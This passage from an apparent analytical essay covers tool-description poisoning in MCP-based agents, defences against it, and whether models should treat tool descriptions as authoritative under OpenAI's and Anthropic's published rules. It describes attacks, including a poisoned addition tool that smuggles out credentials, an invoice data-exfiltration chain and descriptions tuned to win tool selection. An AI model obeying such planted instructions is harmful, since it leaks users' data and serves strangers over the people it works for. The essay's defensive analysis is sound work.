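The simplest defence is for someone to read the full text before approving a tool. Invariant Labs recommends that clients show users the description that the model receives, and Microsoft advises companies to review changes to descriptions as carefully as changes to a system prompt. A reader may well spot an instruction to open unrelated files, but a plausible lie about what the tool does is harder to catch because checking it requires the code or a record of the tool's behaviour.

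Clients can do part of the review automatically. Of the seven clients Huang and colleagues tested, none scanned descriptions systematically and five didn't scan them at all. Microsoft suggests looking for commands that don't belong in documentation. But useful descriptions often contain commands too, such as when to call a tool or what date format to use, so a strict filter would flag many legitimate tools, and loosening it would let carefully written attacks through.

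Another option is to have a model rewrite every description in neutral language, though this doesn't correct false claims. In the *ToolTweak* tests, rewriting reduced the tuned tools' average share of selections from 81.6% to 48.6% with DeepSeek's model, but only from 73.6% to 63.3% with GPT-OSS. An even split would have been 20%.

A client can guard against later changes to a tool's definition by storing a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the approved version. When the server sends the definition again, the client hashes it and compares the two. If even one character has changed, the hashes will almost certainly differ, and the client can block the tool. The hash has to cover the schema and its field descriptions as well as the main description, because the model reads those too.

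Keeping a tool description fixed at the version first reviewed protects only as well as that review did, because the client will also keep a hostile description that the review missed. A hash of the text also can't detect when the server's operator changes only the code. *ETDI* proposes tool definitions tied to a verified provider, and rules on what each tool may access. Verification would make it harder to impersonate another company, but a verified provider can still write a false description.

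Honest developers change their tools too, so a client that blocks every change will sometimes block a useful correction. The client could instead ask the user to approve each changed tool again, preferably showing the old and new text side by side, but this could mean many requests. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked MCP servers over successive versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. At that rate, a user who had approved 40 tools would have to review 13 of them again. If nearly all the changes are harmless, users may start approving them without reading. An attacker could also spread a change over several small updates, so it would help to compare each new version with the one the user last reviewed in full, not just with the previous update.

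The remaining defences work even if nobody recognises a hostile description. The program around the model can limit which files a tool may read, which servers the agent may contact, and what data may leave the company. A description can't make an agent send credentials it has no access to. The companies that build and run the applications are largely responsible for setting these limits. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 revision of MCP moves even more of the enforcement from the protocol to these companies.

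These limits have to cover combinations of actions as well as single steps. In Microsoft's invoice example, a rule that checked only the analyst's access to invoices would allow the first step, and a rule that checked only the destination would allow the second. To stop the theft, the program needs a rule about which data each server may receive. The bank-details server might be allowed only a supplier's name and account number. Microsoft recommends inspecting outgoing arguments for sensitive data, and Invariant Labs recommends controls on the flow of data between servers.

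Some harmful tool calls differ from legitimate ones only in a detail that no general rule covers. An email assistant needs permission to write to new addresses, so the program can't tell from the address alone that an attacker chose it. Microsoft therefore recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as sharing data outside the company. The user can catch a wrong recipient only if the dialog shows it. In Claude Desktop and Cline, Huang and colleagues found that users had to scroll sideways to read long arguments, so a person in a hurry could approve a call without seeing the harmful part.

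## Whether models should treat specification text as authoritative

Data limits and approval dialogs restrict an agent from outside, but they leave open how the model should respond to an instruction in a tool description. The model could treat the instruction as authoritative and obey it, or treat it as information to weigh. The difference matters most when the model can't see the point of the instruction, because authority would still give it a reason to act. Information gives it a reason to act only if it bears on something the model is already trying to do.

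### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI (2025) publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by source. Root rules come only from the document, and nobody can override them. System rules come from OpenAI, either in the document or in a system message. Next come instructions from developers, then instructions from users, and then guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. (In this scheme only OpenAI writes system messages, so what most developers call their system prompt is a developer message.)

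To decide which instructions to follow, the model collects every instruction in the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages and gives each one the authority level of its message. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake.

According to the same document, a system or developer message lists the available tools, what each one does and how to call it. If a text's authority depends on where it appears, a tool description has at least the developer's authority.

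The section "Ignore untrusted data by default", by contrast, gives no authority to text in quotation marks, JSON, YAML, XML or a special block for untrusted text in any message, including a developer's. The model must treat instructions inside such text as information unless unquoted text delegates authority to them. Developers normally supply tool definitions as JSON, so this rule might seem to cover them.

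OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't settle whether a model should treat a third party's tool description in a developer message as authoritative. The developer sends the definition as JSON, but OpenAI converts it into another syntax before the model reads it, and the spec doesn't make clear whether the converted text still counts as quoted. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company leaves details such as internal token formats out of the spec because they may change while the desired behaviour stays the same.

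Both literal readings also have odd results. If authority depends on the JSON format, even a description the developer wrote has none. If it depends on location, a stranger's sentence has as much authority as the developer's own, and might have more, since according to OpenAI's guide to function calling, tool definitions go in the system message.

When a developer has pasted in untrusted text without marking it, OpenAI also asks the model to guess where that text begins and ends, and to treat it as quoted. This would cover a third party's tool description if the model could recognize it as one, but a tool definition normally has no field for its author.

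Specification text may have some authority because the user has delegated it. When a user asks a coding agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to act on the repository's AGENTS.md file, README files and relevant code comments, even if the user never mentioned them, because the user has implicitly delegated some authority to them. But the agent should ignore instructions in them that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about those that could have serious side effects. In other cases it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer. Attaching a tool seems to delegate authority to its description in a similar way, but this is an inference, because OpenAI wrote the passage about what tools return, not about tool descriptions.

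OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update mostly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of the model's abilities. A larger revision on October 29 reorganised the rules around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions an updated chain of command, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the new text with the old and finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

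Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on context from past conversations, stored memories, files and tool results. Under it, a model should not use such context merely because it is available, and preferences inferred from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Cornelißen lists no changes concerning tool definitions.

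### Trust in MCP and in Anthropic's constitution

Model Context Protocol (2025) tells implementers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour, particularly its annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also tells them to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool. Annotations are optional labels that a server can attach to a tool: a display title and four others.

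| Annotation | What it states | Assumed if missing | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | True | Examine the output for untrusted content |

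Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts that when annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the standard's creators, raised the concern that they might be pointless if nobody could trust them. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The project compromised by making every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

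The labels differ in how much trust they need, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a client is deciding whether to skip a confirmation because a tool claims to be read-only. Let p be the probability that the claim is false and the call does damage, L the size of the loss, and c the cost of asking the user. Skipping is worthwhile only if

p × L < c.

If asking uses ten cents' worth of the user's attention and a wrongful deletion costs $500, p has to be below 0.10 / 500, or one in 5,000. Few unknown servers deserve that much confidence. A false warning that a tool is destructive, by contrast, costs one needless question. So a client can act on a claim that makes it more careful with little trust in the source, but it needs a lot of trust to act on a claim that makes it less careful. (Needless questions do add up, though.)

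These rules apply to the software that runs the model, and they use "untrusted" mainly to mean that a description might not be true. They don't establish whether the model should obey an instruction in a description. A trusted company's description could be accurate and still include an instruction, neither true nor false, to prefer that company's products. The Model Context Protocol also lists as an open question how annotations should relate to trust and human approval.

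Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from operators (the companies and individuals who build products on it) and from users. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool results as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains a request, Claude should take the request into account but not carry it out just because the email contains it. The constitution treats the accuracy of such sources as a separate question, and Claude may reasonably rely on the output of a well-established programming tool while doubting a low-quality website.

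A tool definition fits awkwardly here too. The operator supplies it along with the operator's own instructions, but someone else may have written it.

### Three positions

One position is that the model should obey the text:

1. A model should follow its developer's instructions unless a higher rule forbids it.
2. The developer chose the tool and sent its definition with the request.
3. By sending the definition, the developer adopted its contents as instructions.
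4. The tool's author knows better than the model how to use the tool.
5. So the model should obey the definition as it would obey the developer.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states this position for third-party tools, but it follows from ranking plain text by its location, and some current practice is close to it. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it, and make no finer distinctions. OpenAI also lets the creators of third-party ChatGPT extensions, such as custom GPTs, act as the developer. However, the user has opened that particular extension, which is different from having its creator's tool on a list with 30 others.

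Premise 3 is the weak one. A developer who connects a server with 40 tools may not have read any of the descriptions, and the server's operator can rewrite them at any time. Under this premise, the developer would be instructing the model to do whatever a stranger writes. Premise 4 doesn't fix this, because an author can know how a tool works without wanting what the user wants. An author who is paid per call, for example, has a reason to ask for unnecessary calls.

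A defender could restrict the argument to descriptions that the developer wrote, or reviewed and then locked against changes. The argument works for those descriptions, but only because the developer has adopted them, and it no longer covers the disputed case.

Another position is that the model should treat the text only as information:

1. Only the people a model works for can give it instructions.
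2. The author of a third-party tool isn't one of them.
3. Passing on someone's text doesn't give that person authority unless the sender delegates it.
4. So the model should use the description as evidence about the tool, in the service of the developer and the user.

Anthropic holds that models should treat text in documents and tool results as evidence, not as instructions, and OpenAI holds the same about quoted text. Hosmer's proposal was stricter, because a client that ignores an annotation doesn't even use it as evidence.

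Tools would still work under this position, because a model can follow a description's formatting requirements without treating them as orders. If a task requires last month's share prices and the model learns that the server accepts only yyyy-mm-dd, it has sufficient reason to write the date that way.

Rules that come without a reason are harder for the information-only view to accommodate. Suppose the description of a laboratory's booking tool forbids runs on consecutive days but doesn't say why. The reason might be a machine that has to cool, a contract or a staff rota. A model with an impatient user could weigh the rule, find no fact that supports it, and book the second run. A defender of the view can reply that the rule's existence is itself good evidence that breaking it does harm. That seems right, but a model that reasons this way will follow nearly every plausible rule about using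 a tool, as if the rule's author had authority over how the tool is used.

Treating a description as information also doesn't protect a model from lies. If a description falsely identifies a tool as the official payments tool, a model may weigh that claim carefully and still believe it.

The remaining position gives the author limited authority:

1. A developer who gives a model a tool wants the model to use it properly.
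2. Using it properly means following its author's rules for calling it.
3. So by attaching the tool, the developer delegates authority over how to call it.
4. Proper use doesn't require the author to direct other tools or to change what the user wants.
5. So the author's authority stops there.

OpenAI's treatment of AGENTS.md has the same structure. Delegation is implicit and limited by both the task and the risk, though OpenAI doesn't apply this approach to tool definitions. Model Context Protocol describes a related idea, graduated trust, in which a company can base its policy on annotations from its own internal servers, while those from a random server on the internet are informational at best.

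An attacker can exploit premise 2 by presenting almost any instruction as a rule for calling the tool. In Invariant Labs' first demonstration of tool poisoning, the stolen credentials left the computer in a call to the attacker's own addition tool. The instruction to include them in that call appears to fall within the attacker's authority as the tool's author.

The position therefore needs a second limit. The author may decide the form of an argument, but the model should send data only if the user's task requires it. Adding two numbers, for example, doesn't require a credentials file. OpenAI similarly warns that even calls through reputable tools can be risky if the destination asks for information the task doesn't need. In its example, a user wants to know about a tax credit, and a web page recommends a link that would contain the user's Social Security number and income. The model should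 look for a legitimate source instead. Applying this limit takes judgement, and models will still miss some lies because some tax services do need an identity number.

The ban on descriptions that give instructions about other tools is also too strict. Google Cloud's description of its query tool recommends the company's read-only query tool, which is useful advice from a company that provides both. It makes more sense to let a provider set rules for all of its own tools, but not for other providers' tools.

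### Five cases

The positions agree on some cases and differ on others. The table assumes a third party wrote all the text except the field description, which the developer wrote.

| Text | Obey | Information only | Limited authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Call this whenever possible" | Call at every opportunity | Call when it helps | Call when it helps |
| "Always run the check before deleting" | Run it, even if the user objects | Run it if it seems useful | Run it unless the user declines |
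| Field description that contradicts the system prompt | No clear answer | Follow the system prompt | Follow the description on format only |
| Context file in a stranger's repository | Follow all of it | Follow what helps the task | Follow the project's own conventions |
| Docstring that is out of date | Follow it until it looks mistaken | Go by the best evidence | Go by the best evidence |

#### "Call this whenever possible"

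A demand for frequent calls concerns whether to call a tool, rather than how to call it. That decision affects the user's time, money and data, and a call can make an answer worse. GPT-5.5, for instance, did worse on short factual questions when researchers required it to search. The obey position therefore gives a poor result here, and the other two positions agree on a better one. A description can still legitimately limit when to call a tool, for example by explaining that the tool covers only US-listed shares.

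Whether a model should follow an instruction in a tool description can depend on who wrote it. Suppose a hospital connects its own drug database to an assistant and writes "call this whenever possible" in the description. The hospital is the developer and wants the assistant to check every answer about a drug, so the assistant has good reason to comply. The same sentence is closer to an advertisement if it comes from a vendor that charges for each lookup. A model that sees only the sentence can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't handle both correctly.

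The application usually knows which server a tool definition came from and could tell the model. OpenAI recommends that developers give the model enough information to judge how trustworthy each tool is. A label naming the source would help only if the model had learned to use it. The application would also have to write the label, because a tool's author could add "written by the developer" to the description.

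#### "Always run the check before deleting"

Suppose this sentence appears in the description of a tool that deletes stored files, and the check is a separate tool that lists what a deletion would remove. Under a literal reading of the limited position, the author may not direct the use of a second tool. But the sentence only sets a condition on using the deletion tool, and both tools come from the same provider. The sentence also makes the model more careful, so following it requires little trust. OpenAI recommends dry runs before actions that are hard to reverse.

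The positions lead to different results when the user says to skip the check. If the description has the developer's authority, it outranks the user, so a storage company could overrule the person who owns the files. It seems better for the model to warn the user that the deletion is permanent and let them decide. OpenAI's latest revision is consistent with this approach. Mowshowitz reports that it moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it, though he adds that this may not change much in practice.

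If the user hasn't mentioned the check, a model that is confident the check is pointless may skip it under the information-only view, but not under the limited-authority view. Limited authority is better here because a confident model is sometimes wrong, the check takes one call, and deleted files can't be recovered.

But if the "check" belongs to another company and requires the files' contents, following the instruction sends the user's data somewhere new, which is how the theft in Microsoft's invoice example worked. The second limit, on what a call may contain, should stop the model from making that call.

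A provider that needs a check to run before each deletion should enforce it on the server rather than rely on a sentence in the tool description. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. The server could make the check a contract by refusing any deletion request that lacks a code which only the check returns.

#### A field description that contradicts the system prompt

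Suppose a developer's system prompt asks for all amounts in euros, but the output schema has a field `amount` described as "total in US dollars". The developer wrote both, so both are authoritative. Either one text is out of date, or the field is a deliberate exception.

The model can't obey both the system prompt and the field description. OpenAI's rule that a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level doesn't resolve the conflict, because both texts arrive with the same request and their order in the model's input depends on the provider's template. If the model treats the field description as information, the system prompt takes precedence. OpenAI's rule about JSON would give the same result if it applies to output schemas.

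That result may still be wrong, because the program that receives the answer presumably follows the schema and could store a euro amount in a dollar column. The field description has less authority than the system prompt but may be better evidence of what the developer needs. Limited authority doesn't resolve this either, because the currency unit is arguably either format or meaning.

In conversation, the model could ask which text to follow, but a fixed schema may leave no place for the question, so the model has to pick one without telling anyone. A developer can avoid this by adding an optional field for reporting problems, although a program or a person then has to read it. In Lin's conflict tests, some models kept to the system prompt while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly followed the schema, so developers can't assume that either one takes priority.

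#### A context file in a stranger's repository

A user downloads an unfamiliar project and asks an agent to fix a bug. The project's AGENTS.md file specifies a code style and a test command, and it includes an instruction to run an installation script from a website before starting work.

The argument for obedience is especially weak here, because the user chose a project and probably never opened the file. The maintainers can decide what code they will accept, so a contributor should respect their style rules even without seeing the point, but they have no say over what happens on the contributor's computer. The agent should therefore follow the style rules and ask before running the script. This fits the idea of limited authority well, and OpenAI's advice on delegated instructions leads to much the same behaviour.

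OpenAI says that an AGENTS.md file in the current directory is likely more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder. It also says that the agent should consider how much the user knows about the instructions and controls them. These considerations conflict when the file is in a stranger's repository, where the user has very little knowledge or control of the instructions. The second should count for more, since anyone can put a file with the right name in the right place.

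How a file reaches the model shouldn't change how much authority its text has, but it would under a rule based on where the text appears. If the agent opens the file itself, the text is a tool output with no authority of its own. If the agent's software copies the same text into a user message, the rule would give it the user's authority, even if a stranger wrote it.

Running a project's tests means running its code, so even the test command carries a risk that reading the file carefully does not remove. OpenAI expects a model to behave differently with a terminal on the user's own computer than with one in a disposable sandbox, and this difference in behaviour probably protects the user more than any judgement about the file.

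#### A docstring that is out of date

Suppose the docstring of a reminder tool specifies the delay in minutes, but a programmer has since changed the code to use seconds. The user asks for a reminder in half an hour, and the model enters 30. A model following any of the three positions would make this call, because it has no other information about the unit.

The views could diverge once the tool replies that it has set the reminder for 30 seconds from now, but each lets the model correct the call. Under the information-only view, the model should correct it because the reply is better evidence than the docstring. Limited authority leads to the same answer, since the power to set rules for a tool doesn't include the power to make a false statement about it true. Even a model that obeys specification text can correct the call under OpenAI's rules, which don't require it to follow instructions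 that seem mistaken. The model should also tell the user about the mismatch so that someone can fix the docstring.

This works only if evidence arrives in time. If the docstring describes a tool as an email preview, but a newer version of the code sends the email, the model gets evidence of the mistake only after the email has gone. As with annotations, a claim that makes the model less careful needs better support than one that makes it more careful. The author's honesty isn't enough support, because an honest author can forget to update a docstring.

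An outdated convention, like those in Xu and Wu's experiment, may never produce any evidence of which side is current.

### Training and tests that cover tool definitions

Published rules are only a partial guide to what models do. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that usually runs up to about three months ahead of its current models. Training may lag behind a revision, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or fail to carry over to new situations. In March 2026, OpenAI released tests that aim to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents them as a measure of how well models follow the document. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec doesn't expressly address third-party tool descriptions, so a high score wouldn't establish how a model treats them.

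OpenAI trains its models on the syntax in which they receive tool definitions. That training presumably rewards calls that fit the definitions, which would teach a model to rely on them but wouldn't necessarily teach it when to disregard them. This could explain the very low refusal rates in MCPTox, which put hostile instructions in tool definitions. The results don't establish the cause, because the researchers tested finished models and didn't vary the training.

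MCPTox also measures only one kind of error. A model that ignored every tool description would resist all of its attacks but get date formats wrong and skip useful checks. Lin's test instead measures which of two conflicting texts a model follows when both come from the same developer.

To test the limited position, researchers could vary the stated author of an instruction (the developer, a third party or nobody), whether it concerns its own tool or another provider's, and whether following it helps or harms the user, for a total of 12 conditions. They would need to count both the useful instructions the model ignores and the harmful ones it follows. A model with the right limits would follow a third party's harmless rule about its own tool but refuse the same party's instruction to redirect an email. A model that followed both or refused both would be reacting to the presence of an instruction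 rather than its scope.

Developers could also state in the system prompt that descriptions from outside servers may set rules for calling their own tools but can't change the user's request, direct another provider's tools or ask for unrelated data. Under OpenAI's rules, this would delegate authority explicitly, in unquoted text from someone entitled to do so. The evidence that it would work is mixed. In Xu and Wu's experiment, one sentence telling the agents which source to follow in a conflict was enough to redirect them. Wang warned five models in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners but left them to decide what to do about it, and only one changed its choices.
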